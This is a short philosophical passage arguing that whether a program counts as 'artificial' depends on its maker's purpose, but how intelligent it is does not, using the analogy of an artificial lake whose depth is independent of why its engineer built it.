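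We could call this program intelligent but not artificial, or artificial only in the sense that people built the computer. Either way, the disagreement would be about the word "artificial". An artificial lake needs an engineer who wanted water there, but its depth doesn't depend on why she wanted it. Similarly, the maker's purpose may help us decide whether something is an artificial intelligence, but not how intelligent it is.
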